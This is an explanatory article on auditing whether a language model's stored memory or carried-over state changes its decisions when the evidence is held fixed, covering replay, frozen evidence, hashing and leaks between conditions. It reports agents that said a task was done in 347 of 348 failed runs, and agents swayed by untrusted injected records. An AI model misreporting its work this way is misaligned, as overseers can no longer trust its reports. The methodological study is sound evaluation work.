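# Testing whether a model's memory and internal state change its decisions when the evidence is held fixed

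## What the audit tests and why task scores cannot answer it

A language model that keeps records of its past may decide a case differently because of that past, even when the case has not changed. A memory audit tests for this by holding fixed the evidence the decision should rest on, changing only what the system carries over from earlier, and comparing the resulting decisions.

Suppose a customer asks Steam, the online games shop, to refund a co-op game bought nine days earlier and played for three hours, because an update removed the online mode advertised on the store page. The policy guarantees a refund only within 14 days and under two hours of play, and leaves other requests to discretionary review. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave this request to the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash six times in each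 of several conditions. With no past cases attached, the model approved the request once. With three similar past cases attached, each recorded as denied, it never approved. When the researchers changed only those three decisions from DENY to APPROVE, it approved all six times.

The researchers tested only close calls, meaning requests that the model had sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no past cases. Across 65 such requests under nine public policies, switching the recorded decisions raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points. We can infer little about clear-cut requests from the size of this increase. Someone checking any single run would have seen a policy, a request and a verdict with a sensible reason.

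### How a model with fixed weights acquires a past

Developers usually leave a model's weights fixed once it is in service, so its work on one case can affect a later decision only through something other than the weights. *State* is whatever a system carries from its past into the present decision, apart from its fixed weights and the case material. *Memory* is the part of state kept in a store that somebody can read or replace, such as a notes file or a database.

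The transcript is the most obvious way for state to carry over between decisions. When an assistant handles many items in one conversation, it sees the earlier exchanges along with each new item. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave twelve models the same piece of code, forum comment or meal to judge, either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier turns in which most answers were the same. The probability of a "no" changed by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier turns changed it as much as fifty did.

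Long transcripts cost money and eventually exceed the model's context window, so many systems condense them. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *memory writer* for the procedure that turns past events into stored state. It may compose a summary, fill a table of records or update a learned representation. *Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) describes two ways that stored material reaches the model in a memory system called Mem0. The surrounding software searches the store with the text of each new task and pastes the results into the model's instructions, and the agent can also run its own searches later. Agents built to review other systems' work may deliberately carry information from past cases into new ones. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an "experience memory" that turns earlier evaluations into pools of known failures or critique templates for use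 in later cases.

Some state is not text. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (Zhang, Xiang and Chen, 2026) mentions robot policies that summarise their history in a recurrent state, a block of numbers the network updates at each step and feeds back to itself. A network processing a long input also holds activations, the numbers it computes internally, for the earlier part while it works on the later part. People can't read these numbers like a note, but an experimenter with access to the network can still replace them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents whose state persists between sessions, adds items that few people would think of as memory, such as open task lists, permissions and cached credentials.

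### Why the experimenter has to declare what counts as evidence

*Evidence* is the case material a decision should rest on, such as documents, observations and tool results. Identifying this material requires a judgement about the task, because the text alone doesn't show what the decision should rest on.

In the refund desk example, the three past cases came back from a lookup tool, just like any other tool result. Yao and colleagues could reasonably count them as state rather than evidence because the model's instructions were to decide by applying the written criteria to the verified facts. In an office where earlier decisions bind later ones, the same three cases would be evidence, and a model that ignored them would be making a mistake.

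Some decisions can only be made from memory. Zhang and colleagues studied a robot that picks up a block from one of two trays and must later return it to the same tray. When the robot has to choose, both trays are empty and the camera image is the same whichever tray the block came from. The remembered origin is evidence in the ordinary sense, but the experimenter counts it as state because it is what the test varies, and counts the current image and instruction as evidence. The robot has failed if its choice of tray does not follow its memory, whereas at the refund desk a verdict that follows the stored decisions is a concern.

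A single stored item can also contain both harmless and misleading content. *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026) gives the example of a stored question about whether eating citrus raises the chance of scurvy, with the figures (0.72 with citrus, 0.41 without) and the answer "Yes". The new query repeats the set-up but supplies probabilities from an intervention (0.38 with citrus, 0.41 without), which no longer support a "Yes". Most of the memory harmlessly repeats what is in the new query, but the old answer depends on figures that no longer apply.

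Memory also creates a risk of counting the same evidence twice. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) treats a memory as a compact record distilled from earlier interactions, and its audit procedure does not count memories as independent evidence for claims that come from the same history. If a note reports that a payslip confirmed an applicant's income, and the payslip is also in the file, the file contains only one proof of income.

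### The quantity the audit estimates

Once the line is in place, one can write a decision as

Y = f(E, M, r)

where Y is the output, E the evidence, M the state and r a random draw. The draw is there because language models usually sample their words, and may answer the same input differently on different tries. The function f stands for everything that stays put, including the weights, the instructions and the sampling settings. Zhang and colleagues write their robot's action in almost the same form, as a frozen policy applied to a current input and a memory under a given random seed.

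The *direct effect* of putting state M1 in place of state M0 is the average, over random draws, of

f(E, M1, r) − f(E, M0, r)

For a refund, approval counts as 1 and denial as 0. M0 is no past cases, and M1 is the three cases marked APPROVE. The approval rate goes from 1/6 to 6/6, so the estimated effect is 5/6, or 83 percentage points. If M1 is instead the three cases marked DENY, the estimate is −1/6, a difference of one decision that chance could easily produce. Comparing the APPROVE version with the DENY version gives 100 percentage points. So "the effect of memory" is defined only once the memory, the alternative it is compared with, and the evidence are specified.

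Commercial models seldom let an experimenter reuse exactly the same random draw r. The experimenter can still estimate the average difference from separate batches of fresh runs, because the average of the differences equals the difference between the two averages. However, separate batches can't show for which individual draws the decision would have changed.

The effect is called direct because E is the same on both sides of the subtraction. In a live run, an agent's notes may also lead it to open different documents, and the total effect includes any resulting change in its decisions.

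The definition also assumes that the experimenter sets M. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes this as do(C = S), meaning that the experimenter gives the model a chosen set of memories S as its context, whatever it would otherwise have received. Observation takes less computation. *When to Forget* (2026), for instance, scores each memory by the success rate of the episodes in which the agent retrieved it, weighted by how influential the agent judged it to be. This needs two counters per memory and no extra runs, but a memory that happens to be retrieved on easy tasks will get a high score even if it contributed nothing.

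The same difficulty affects one of the better-known findings about agents with memory. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the computational linguistics conference ACL, reports that when the current task closely resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output, an effect the paper calls *experience-following*. The three agents in the 2025 preprint write code to query hospital records, plan driving trajectories and classify network attacks, mostly using GPT-4o-mini. The agents may well be copying their records, but the correlation cannot establish this because the retriever selects M for its resemblance to E. A model with no memory would also tend to give similar outputs to similar inputs, and many of the stored outputs came from the same model.

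Another experiment in the preprint comes closer to a causal test. Xiong and colleagues kept the driving agent's retrieved examples but replaced the trajectories stored in them with correct ones, and a performance gap appeared immediately. This is an intervention on M, but its outcome measure is a running success rate, so it shows that the stored content mattered overall without showing which decisions it changed.

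### Where the usual measures fall short

A high task score does not show that a model's memory changes its decisions, although task success is the most common evidence that a memory works. Mem-0, a robot policy, completed a block-swapping task in 19 of 20 trials. But when Zhang and colleagues gave it two different memories at a late decision in that task, it made the same choice under both, even though the two histories called for different choices.

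Success rates can mislead because a system can recover from a wrong choice and still succeed. *Beyond Success Rate* (Luo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated shell game that counts any touch of the right cup as a win, even after a wrong guess. The robot went first to the right cup in only 88 of its 177 successful episodes, and in 88 of 178 when memory reads were blocked. The researchers ran this check after the fact, but the similar results make it hard to credit the wins to memory.

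Comparing accuracy with memory on and off does intervene on memory, but gains and losses can cancel in the score. Luo and colleagues explain that if switching memory off turns b successes into failures and c failures into successes across n matched trials, the score falls by (b − c)/n, while the outcome changes in (b + c)/n of the trials. With 20 of each in 100 trials, the score stays the same even though 40 outcomes change.

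Comparing accuracy with the memory on and off also doesn't show what in the memory the system responds to. In *ReplayLens*, Xu and colleagues trained two memory writers that led to the same choices as each other, both with the history in place and with the memory empty. When they moved intact records to new positions in the history, none of the choices changed with one writer, but 54% to 80% changed with the other across five separate fits.

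A null result on this measure is just as hard to interpret. The MemUse study, *Delivered, Not Used*, covers 8,000 runs of a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. With every memory configuration, the agent's solve rate was within 0.4 percentage points of its rate without memory. Yet Xu and colleagues had a second model review the recorded runs, and of the 714 delivered entries that the agent had acted on, it rated 421 as helpful and 16 as harmful. Of the 16 runs with harmful use, 5 passed anyway. These ratings are observational, and the paper says that they are not counterfactual effects. They still make it unsafe to conclude from an unchanged solve rate that the agent did not use its memory.

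Retrieval tests measure whether a system returns the right record, but a system can pass them and still fail to apply that record. In an example from *Keep It InMind* (2026), a system recalls a user's tree-nut allergy when asked about it, then recommends macarons. Most of the systems tested in that paper answered direct requests for a stored fact almost perfectly. When the question only implied that the fact was relevant, the fact reached the model's context in 0.8% to 12% of runs, depending on the search method and the system. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) notes that a record's presence in the context does not establish that the agent used it. In the MemUse runs, the agent left 51% to 80% of the relevant delivered entries unused.

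The model's own explanation may not identify what changed its decision either. When DeepSeek approved the Steam refund, its explanation cited the loss of the advertised co-op mode as a valid ground under the policy's second criterion, "as in similar past cases". The customer's complaint appeared word for word in the six denials too, so it did not make the difference, although a reader of the explanation would take it for the deciding fact. The mention of past cases is a hint, but it does not reveal that three recorded decisions changed the outcome.

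A model can write out its reasoning and still give a verdict that doesn't follow from it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) had models acting as judges list the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. On most of the claims where a judge overrode conflicting evidence, it had written down the counterevidence in the same exchange. Requiring a model to label the status of its memory before it decides does not solve this problem. *Explicit State Elicitation Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that where each label maps onto one answer, forcing the label only forces the answer and leaves the mechanism untested. A self-report is another output, so it needs its own test against changes in the state.

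### How rarely anyone checks

Ding and colleagues coded 435 works on persistent agents by the operations each one deals with. Retrieval appears in 269, writing in 200, audit in 88 (about a fifth), and rollback, which means undoing decisions that a bad record caused, in 27. They describe these counts as scoping estimates. They searched for work on governance, which if anything should have inflated the audit count.

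In the survey, "audit" means reconstructing which records justified an action. It does not require changing a record and rerunning the decision, so the 88 cannot all be counted as intervention tests, and the number of intervention tests is unknown. Even reconstruction needs information that most memory systems do not keep. They store the content of a record, but seldom where it came from or which later actions relied on it. An investigator can then see what the memory contains now, but cannot recover what information the agent had when it decided.

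## Choosing the decision and the pair of histories

Before running anything, the experimenter should write down the claim the audit will test. The claim names a *state carrier*, which is the specific place where the state is stored and can be changed, such as a notes file. It also names the decision, the output to record, and the response expected under each of two histories.

These choices can change the result even for the same model and task. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin et al., 2026) studied what happens when an agent's tools change without notice. In one task, an agent booked a meeting and listed the participants in a field called "attendees", as the calendar service required. The researchers then renamed the field "guests" and sent a second booking request with a tool definition that listed the new name. Agents still wrote "attendees" in 65% of runs. The service accepts such a call but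 ignores the unknown field, so it stores a meeting with no participants.

The researchers measured how much outdated experience lowered agents' success rate compared with agents whose experience was still valid. On tasks that agents could rarely do without memory, the drop was 53 percentage points when the earlier task was still in the conversation, 27 when the agent carried its experience over in a memory file, and 20 when it received only the best-matching entries from that file. Because the drop depends on how the agent receives its experience, a claim about "the agent's memory" in general is too vague to test.

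The choice of output matters just as much. Qwen3.8-Flash, one of the six models, used the outdated form in 88% of its first calls, yet it completed every task because it always read back the stored result and corrected it. Outdated experience would therefore show a strong effect in an audit of this model's first calls but no effect in an audit of the finished bookings.

A single tool call can also contain several decisions. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that has to email a contract to Alice while its context includes a stale address. The stale address is irrelevant to whether the agent should send an email, but the agent could use it instead of the correct one. They therefore score the choice of tool and each of its arguments separately.

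Writing down the expected response in advance separates predictions from discoveries. For most conditions with complete documentation, Xu and colleagues registered their predictions, exclusion rules and analysis code before the run, and all fifteen of their directional predictions held. They made no prediction about a general instruction to check the documentation before writing, which lowered success from 46% to 29% when placed in the system prompt. That result is surprising enough to need a fresh test before anyone relies on it.

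### Four kinds of case

*Sensitivity* means only that the output changes when the state changes. Whether the change is right depends on how the history relates to the evidence. The table shows this for the decision of how many bags to add to a flight booking. The last row comes from a task by Liao and colleagues, and the other rows are variations on it.

| The history is... | Current request | The two histories | Predicted output |
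|---|---|---|---|
| needed to decide | "The same number of bags as last time" | Last booking had two bags / had four bags | Two / four |
| a repeat of the evidence | "Two bags" | A note that the user wants two bags / no note | Two under both |
| irrelevant | "Two bags" | An earlier chat about museum tickets / no earlier chat | Two under both |
| outdated or contradicted by the evidence | "Two bags" | An old preference for four bags / no stored preference | Two under both |

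When the request refers to the last booking, the number of bags should change with the history. The *warranted choice*, the one the supplied history justifies, is two bags in one condition and four in the other. A model that books two bags both times has not used its memory. The choice a robot makes between two empty trays should also depend on the history. When the request itself says "two bags", a change in the number shows that the history influenced the model without justification.

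Experimenters should check that a decision needs history by removing the history altogether. In some of the *Experience Rot* tasks, the first request introduced two people as the user's review panel, and the second asked for a meeting with "my review panel". Agents that had not seen the first request succeeded in 3% to 10% of tasks of this kind. If they had often succeeded, a model's failure to use its memory would have been hard to detect.

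Some cases belong to two kinds at once, because the agent needs its memory but the memory is wrong. In another set of tasks, the documentation gave the range of a value, such as priority 1 to 4, without stating which end was highest. The first request showed which end was highest, and the service then reversed the order without notice. Agents succeeded in 63% of these tasks without experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. Xu and colleagues did not preregister this part of the study.

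An agent's first call in such a case is hard to fault, since nothing in front of it contradicted its memory. A better prediction is that the agent will check the stored result and correct it. When the researchers told agents to do this, success rose from 23% to 69%, but these agents needed more than three times as many model calls as agents with valid experience.

Editing the evidence can also turn one kind of case into another. In the baggage task, Qwen3-4B booked two bags when it saw both the current instruction for two and the old preference for four. It booked four when the current instruction was removed, and two again when the old preference was removed as well. Both of the later runs lacked the current instruction, so the old preference accounts for the difference between them. But Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt with evidence removed may no longer determine a right answer,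 which makes it less clear that booking four bags was an error.

### History that should make no difference

In the AMEL experiment, Temkit tested how irrelevant history affects models' judgments of 63 items (code, comments and meals). The earlier answers were 90% "no" in one condition, 90% "yes" in another, and evenly split in a third. These answers had no bearing on whether the next piece of code was ready for production. Temkit ran each condition ten times, for about 84,000 model calls in all.

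In 15.3% of the comparisons, a model's most common answer with the history differed from its most common answer without it. Some of these reversals would occur by chance where a model's answers were almost evenly split. The average effect was small (Cohen's d = −0.17, about a sixth of a standard deviation). The effect was −0.36 on the items where a model's answers varied most without any history, and −0.15 on those where they all agreed.

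The direction of the effect is less clear than the paper suggests. Temkit concludes that history pulls models towards its more common answer, with an overall drift towards "no", but by the paper's own formula all three kinds of history made "yes" more common. The score is the change in the rate of a target answer, which is "no" after mostly-"no" and evenly split histories, and "yes" after mostly-"yes" histories. The average score was −11.3 percentage points after mostly-"no" histories, −10.1 after evenly split ones and +5.3 after mostly-"yes" ones.

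In a separate test, consistent with the formula, two small models judging code gave "yes" a higher probability after either a mostly-"no" or a mostly-"yes" history than after no history. The study's main reported shift of five points is the average of the three signed scores, which partly cancel. The same scores average about nine points when expressed as changes in the rate of "yes". The experiment is good evidence that irrelevant history changes verdicts, but weak evidence that models copy the answers in that history.

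A comparison with an empty history also can't show which feature of the earlier conversation matters. Temkit therefore replaced 50 evenly split judgements with 50 factual questions, such as the capital of France. On the code items, the shift fell from 30 points to 5 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45 to 18 for Llama 3.2 3B. For these two models, most of the effect depended on the earlier exchanges being judgements.

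### Changing a record's source or validity

When history conflicts with the evidence, an experimenter can keep a record's content fixed and change only its status. Liao and colleagues varied the record's stated source in 450 tasks, each with a single correct action. They added one sentence to each task, marked either as trusted and current or as untrusted and external. In a task where the correct action was to exchange some items, the added sentence either supported that action ("C3100 requests an item exchange") or competed with it ("Cancel Order, not Exchange Items"). The prompt included a policy specifying which sources could determine the model's action.

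Across five open-weight models, changing only the source label changed the action in 5.4% of the competing cases and 1.7% of the supporting ones. The supporting sentences mostly repeated what the prompt already established and made little difference to the error rate, which was 6.7% without the added sentence and 6.0% with an untrusted supporting one.

Most of the changes in the competing cases were improvements. Relabelling the sentence from trusted to untrusted turned a wrong action into a right one in 4.0% of cases, and a right action into a wrong one in 1.2%. Treating every changed output as a failure would have counted these corrections against the models. However, the models did not fully discount untrusted competing sentences, which still raised the error rate from 6.7% to 9.5%. The effect varied widely across models, with errors rising from 20.5% to 28.1% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and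 falling slightly for Qwen3-4B.

The scoring is open to question when the competing sentence carried the trusted label. The policy allowed trusted current records to determine the action, so a model that followed that sentence had a reason to, even though the answer key marked it wrong. The source label was also just text in the prompt, so the audit does not show whether models keep track of where a record came from when it arrives through a real memory system.

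Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Governance-State Corruption in Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, kept the stored content fixed and corrupted its validity status, which records whether an item is current, superseded or deleted. They deleted the status, reversed it, brought back an expired one, or made two statuses conflict. They built 2,080 pairs of clean and corrupted states from 731 cases in three existing benchmarks and ran them on six models. In a further condition, they restored the correct status.

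The clearest results come from a smaller panel of 298 matched sets of answers. On questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark built from long chat histories, accuracy fell from 71% to 30% when the status was corrupted and returned to 70% when it was restored. The results for the full set are harder to interpret because the automatic scorer agreed with a more careful evaluation on only 60 of 96 LongMemEval answers. In a separate check for chance variation, two runs on the same clean input disagreed in 9 of 30 LongMemEval cases.

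In 96.25% of pairs, the corruption also changed which records the model received, because the surrounding software used the status to decide which ones to show. In one example, a user asked for a list of current to-do items and memory held two. One item's status was missing, so the software showed the models only the other. All six models failed, since they could not list an item they had not received.

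The fall in accuracy therefore reflects how validity status affects the whole memory system, including the software that filters records. It does not show whether a model would notice that a record it reads is out of date. When the corruption left the visible records unchanged, average scores fell by only 1.3 points, compared with 26 points when the records changed, although these figures rely on the weaker scorer. An audit should specify in its claim whether the state carrier is text that the model reads or a field that only the software reads.

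### Histories from the agent and histories from the researcher

Researchers often write the histories themselves so that two versions can differ in a single detail. Xu and colleagues found that supplied histories can hide the failure they were looking for. They ran the same final tasks after a silent tool change. In some runs, the agent had done an earlier task itself. In others, the researchers supplied a transcript of that task with a correct call for the old version of the tool, followed by either a check of the stored result or a short message that the task was done.

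After their own earlier work, agents succeeded in 46% of the final tasks and checked the result of their first call in 30%. After a hand-written history that included a check, they succeeded in 88% and checked in 84%, because they had copied the checking step along with the outdated call. A researcher using only the hand-written histories would have estimated that outdated experience lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points, but with the agents' own histories it lowered the rate by 54.

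The checking step does not explain the whole difference. After hand-written histories that left out this step, agents checked their results in 17% of runs, less often than after their own histories, yet they succeeded in 58% of runs. Something else about the agents' own histories must matter, but the experiment does not identify it.

An agent's own records are not reliable evidence of success either. Among runs with complete documentation and outdated experience, 348 failed, and in 347 of those the agent ended by reporting that the task was done. Anyone collecting histories for an audit therefore has to check what the agent did. Xu and colleagues allowed up to ten tries at the earlier task and kept an attempt only if the stored result matched the request. This excluded 127 of 12,624 runs, mostly because three models never succeeded with a service that numbers Monday as day 0. The results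 for those models on weekday changes therefore cover a narrower set of histories.

Results can also mislead when the history builds up during the test. Temkit had three models judge 21 items in a single conversation, so each model's earlier answers became its history. In one ordering, with the good items first and the bad ones last, the rate of "no" rose from 7% to 100%. Temkit attributes the rise to the accumulating answers, but a judge with no memory would also have said "no" more often towards the end, because the items got worse.

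An experimenter can keep much of the realism by saving a history the agent produced and changing only the item under test. Both versions then show the same habits, such as whether the agent checks a result.

### Selecting cases and hiding the expected answers

The experimenter has to choose the cases without looking at how the model responds to the two histories. Suppose a model's memory has no effect on its decisions, and it approves each of 100 borderline requests half the time. If it judges every request once under each history, about 50 will receive different verdicts by chance. If the experimenter keeps those 50 and drops the rest as uninformative, they will wrongly report that memory changed all 50 decisions.

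Liu and colleagues avoided this by fixing their cases and corruptions before the main runs, without using any model outputs. But all the cases involving deleted records came from one benchmark, so nobody can separate the effect of deletion from the peculiarities of that benchmark.

Researchers can legitimately select close calls from runs without any history, as the refund study did, if they fix the selection rule in advance and limit their conclusions to close calls. The baseline for the comparison should come from fresh runs, because one stray approval during selection can make a near-certain denial look like a close call, and the next batch will tend to contain more denials whatever the history.

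Discarding outputs after the run is also a form of selection. Temkit excluded the 7.1% of replies that could not be read as a clear "yes" or "no". The excluded share was 9.7% without history and 6.3% after mostly-"no" histories. The overall effect could be anywhere from −0.03 to −0.32, depending on what one assumes about the missing answers, so the written claim should include the rule for unreadable answers.

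Expected answers need to be checked separately, because they depend on someone's judgement of what the history justifies. Liao and colleagues asked three outside annotators to relabel part of their material by deciding which items could properly support each action. The annotators' consensus matched the researchers' labels 78.9% of the time.

The experimenter must also keep the expected answer out of the prompt. A model that sees the answer, or a label such as "corrupted memory", can respond correctly without using the history as intended. Liu and colleagues hid the condition labels from their models, and tests of causal state binding hide the target action. Xu and colleagues worded the calendar's read-back neutrally, so an agent could see that a meeting had no participants without learning whether the correct field was "attendees" or "guests".

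Even a general hint can change the result considerably. When Liao and colleagues removed the policy about permitted sources from the prompt, errors with untrusted competing sentences rose from 9.5% to 14.9%, and for Mistral-Small from 2.7% to 20.8%. With the policy in place, the test measures how well a model follows a stated rule about sources. To test whether the model would discount a doubtful record unprompted, an experimenter has to leave the policy out.

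## Freezing the evidence and restoring the decision point

After choosing the cases and histories, the experimenter needs *frozen evidence*, which is evidence captured once and supplied identically to every compared run. The *decision point* is the moment when the experimenter queries the model and records its output for comparison.

The experimenter first records everything the decision could depend on, copies the record, restores a separate copy for each condition and checks that the copies match. They change the state only after this check, because if they edited the memory first, they could no longer tell an intended difference from an accidental one.

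### What to record

For the Steam refund request, the record would contain the model's instructions, the policy, the customer's message, the definition of the lookup tool and the three past cases the tool returned. It would also contain the exact model version, the sampling settings and the date. The date matters if the software calculates the age of a purchase from the computer's clock. A rerun one week later would then present the nine-day-old purchase as sixteen days old, past the policy's 14-day limit, and the experimenter might wrongly blame the memory for a denial.

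The experimenter should save the text that reached the model as well as the files it came from. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on choosing what agents read from memory, points out that the same files can yield a different prompt under a different harness, the software that assembles the model's input and runs its tools. Some harnesses select fragments anew for each task, so two related tasks can receive different fragments even when the rules and the model are unchanged. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) recommends storing the inputs themselves rather than relying on a recipe for regenerating them, and warns that a recipe rerun months later reproduces a different system.

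How much else to save depends on the decision. For a single reply from a model that cannot call tools, the saved request and settings are enough to repeat the question. If the agent can read a database or act on its surroundings, the experimenter must also save the files, databases, running programs and counters it might read or change. In their robot audit, Zhang and colleagues held fixed the camera images, the robot's sense of its own position, the instruction, the most recent actions, the controller's internal state and the clocks. They also checked that the physical scene was the same, although the robot's policy had no direct access to it.

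### Six preconditions for a replay

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, sets out what a record must contain before anyone can rerun a past decision with one condition altered:

1. the exact identity of the model, including its version or checkpoint
2. the full input, the tool definitions and any relevant memory or policy state
3. the random seed or sampling settings, or a statement of how much the output may vary
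4. what a monitor (a second system that watches the agent) was able to see
5. the permissions and policy in force
6. enough detail to recreate the environment and the side effects of tools

The fourth and fifth items are on the list because an experimenter cannot alter a condition that nobody recorded. The experimenter also needs a record of any notes the agent had when it decided.

Solozobov scored four existing records and reports that none met the preconditions. No record could have passed in full, because his released tool does not check items 2, 3, 4 or 6, and the field that covers the policy half of item 5 can never score higher than "partial". The finding about model identity is more informative. All three real records referred to a model, but none specified the exact version. One of the three came from an offline test with a mock model, and the fourth record was a synthetic example.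 The sample is too small to show how common this gap is, but anyone planning an audit can easily check their own logs for it.

### Restoring the copies and checking that they match

An experimenter can restore a decision point by loading a saved snapshot or by repeating the recorded actions from the start. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses the second method with agents working in a simulated back office for an online shop. Before the researchers intervene, the software re-executes every recorded action and checks that each observation is byte-for-byte identical to the original. This works because each tool's result depends only on the state of the simulated office and the arguments the tool receives. *Inquest* (2026), a system that uses logs to locate faulty code, applies the same principle to memory. Its tools depend only on a snapshot of the code, the memory pool and the query,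 so replaying a recorded run gives identical tool results.

Comparing large records directly is slow, so researchers usually compare hashes. A hash function turns a record of any size into a short string. The same bytes always give the same string, and changing one byte will in practice give a different one. Canale and Soulis store a hash of each task's starting state, and their software will not run a task if the program that generates it has changed. A missing file should also count as a failure. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* counts a source as verified only if the file was found and its hash matched.

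Experimenters should make these checks before they see any output, because otherwise they could explain away an unwelcome result by finding a small mismatch afterwards. Zhang and colleagues excluded a pair of histories if the current inputs failed the equality check, and never replaced an excluded pair after seeing the robot's action. *StateGuard* (2026), which creates altered versions of recorded data-analysis runs, also discards any version that differs from the original before the point of intervention.

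After the copies pass, the experimenter changes the chosen state carrier and compares the complete requests again. The refund requests should differ only in three words, each changed from DENY to APPROVE. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) notes that branching from a frozen state does not by itself establish a cause. The study must also repeat the runs and account for other influences, such as running one condition in the morning and the other at night.

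### What matching hashes can miss

A hash covers only what the experimenter recorded. If two snapshots both omit something that affects the outcome, their hashes will still match.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, demonstrated this with a snapshot system they built for an agent benchmark. They restored each saved state five times and compared the hashes of the copies. All 144 checks passed, covering 108 distinct states because the two chosen stopping points coincided in some tasks. To confirm that the comparison could detect errors, they made three kinds of edit in each of 15 states: raising a counter, changing a cell in a grid, and dropping the last message. It detected all 45.

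They then switched on a benchmark feature that makes tool calls fail at random. The benchmark decides which calls fail by reading from a random stream, a sequence of numbers generated from a seed. The original run had already used part of the sequence by the decision point. The snapshot did not record how far the run had got, so a restored copy started from a different place in the sequence and different calls failed.

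Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 states with a fixed script in place of a model, and gave each restored copy the same seed as its original run. The five copies of each state always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The differences disappeared once the researchers also saved and restored the position in the random stream. Comparing the restored copies only with each other would not have exposed the problem, because they were all missing that position.

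The final score did not reveal the omission either, because the script retried failed calls until they worked and every run ended with the same result. These runs used no model, so they do not show how often such an omission would change a model's decision.

Other kinds of state are just as easy to miss. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses a physics simulation in which an agent often succeeds by keeping two objects in contact for long enough. Restoring the objects' positions without the timers that track this contact would lose the progress towards success. In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied saved database files back into place, but the software kept using the databases held in the computer's working memory. No error message appeared, and only a comparison of the restored contents revealed the failure.

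What the experimenter hashes also matters. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a study by Min and colleagues that rebuilt AppWorld states at 590 points by re-executing recorded code. The study's check hashed the task and the code to be executed, but not the resulting state. The same code can produce different states if anything random happens during execution, and nobody has measured whether the states in that study matched.

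To check whether restoring a run affects the model's decisions by itself, an auditor can restore a copy, leave its history unchanged, let it continue, and compare it with the original run or with a separate run of the same steps. Canale and Soulis do something similar when they replay an agent's original action through the restoring software, which shows the effect of a restart alone. A memory audit can likewise write the original notes back through the software it uses to insert the altered ones.

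More repeats will not correct a bad restoration. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a method for training coding agents, researchers deliberately corrupted some of the replayed steps. Averaging two replays instead of using one recovered 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points of performance. But this noise shifted results about equally in both directions, and the paper warns that averaging generally cannot remove an error that always shifts them the same way.

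### The case for an executed counterfactual

Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran these tests to support a broader argument about explaining agent failures. Researchers commonly have a person or a model read the finished transcript and name the cause of the failure. That reader can find an earlier mistake, but cannot tell from the transcript whether the run would have succeeded without it.

Their example comes from ActBench, a set of agent-safety tests. In 84.9% of the runs that ended in unsafe behaviour, the harmful material came through a service's response rather than from local files or memory. But 84.6% of the tasks delivered the material that way, so the figure largely reflects how the benchmark was built. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour, the researchers could not tell whether the figure came from the benchmark's design or from agents being especially vulnerable to service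 responses.

One proposal is that anyone who blames a failure on an agent's history should continue the same agent from the same restored state, changing only the part of the history that the explanation names. The experimenter might correct a past error, attribute the same words to a different source, substitute neutral text of the same length, or insert a new error. They could also use an estimation method instead of testing each case, provided the method has been validated against tests that were actually run.

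The researcher should measure and report how well the restoration worked. If the conclusion depends on exact replay, the researcher should report how often restored runs with unchanged histories match the original under the same random draws. If it concerns only average behaviour, the researcher should show that restored and original runs agree within a margin fixed in advance. In either case, the researcher should also show that the check can detect a real difference.

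Most studies fall short of this standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model identified a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent, and the other identified three. These counts are only a rough indication, because the models read summaries rather than full papers, and the papers came from the researchers' own reading list. Pakhomov and Nijkamp have not yet run an experiment that meets the standard either.

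Changing an agent's history without changing the world can also create a mismatch between the two. Suppose an agent cancels the wrong order and writes this down. If the experimenter deletes the note but leaves the order cancelled, the agent faces a cancellation it has no record of, which might never happen in ordinary use. This still tests the direct effect of the note. To learn what would have happened without the mistake, the experimenter has to branch the run before the cancellation.

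### Leaks between conditions

A *leak* is any unintended difference between conditions, or any material that passes from one condition into another. Live search is a common source. In *DR Tulu* (2025), researchers sent each of 100 queries to Google twice. When the two calls were almost simultaneous, on average only about 7.7 of the top ten snippets appeared in both results, and 5.6 had the same rank. The results differed more when the calls were a week apart. An experimenter can spot this leak by comparing the text each condition received for the same query.

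*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) advises running all compared agents within a short period and, where possible, saving the raw search responses for replay. A short period alone is not enough, as the near-simultaneous Google calls show. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) avoids live search by giving agents a fixed collection of documents that people have checked. This need not make the task unrealistic: *DR³-Eval* (2026) compared a fixed collection with live search on a subset of English tasks, using two models, and found no obvious systematic bias. But if an agent with altered memory sends a query with no saved response, the evidence is no longer fixed, and the experiment starts to measure the total effect.

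Cutting off the network can cause another mismatch. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reran archived software tests and reached a verdict that differed from the recorded one in 23 cases, or 1.19%. Nine of these involved tests that fetch a web page, which the original runs could reach and the isolated reruns could not. A saved copy of the page would have avoided the problem.

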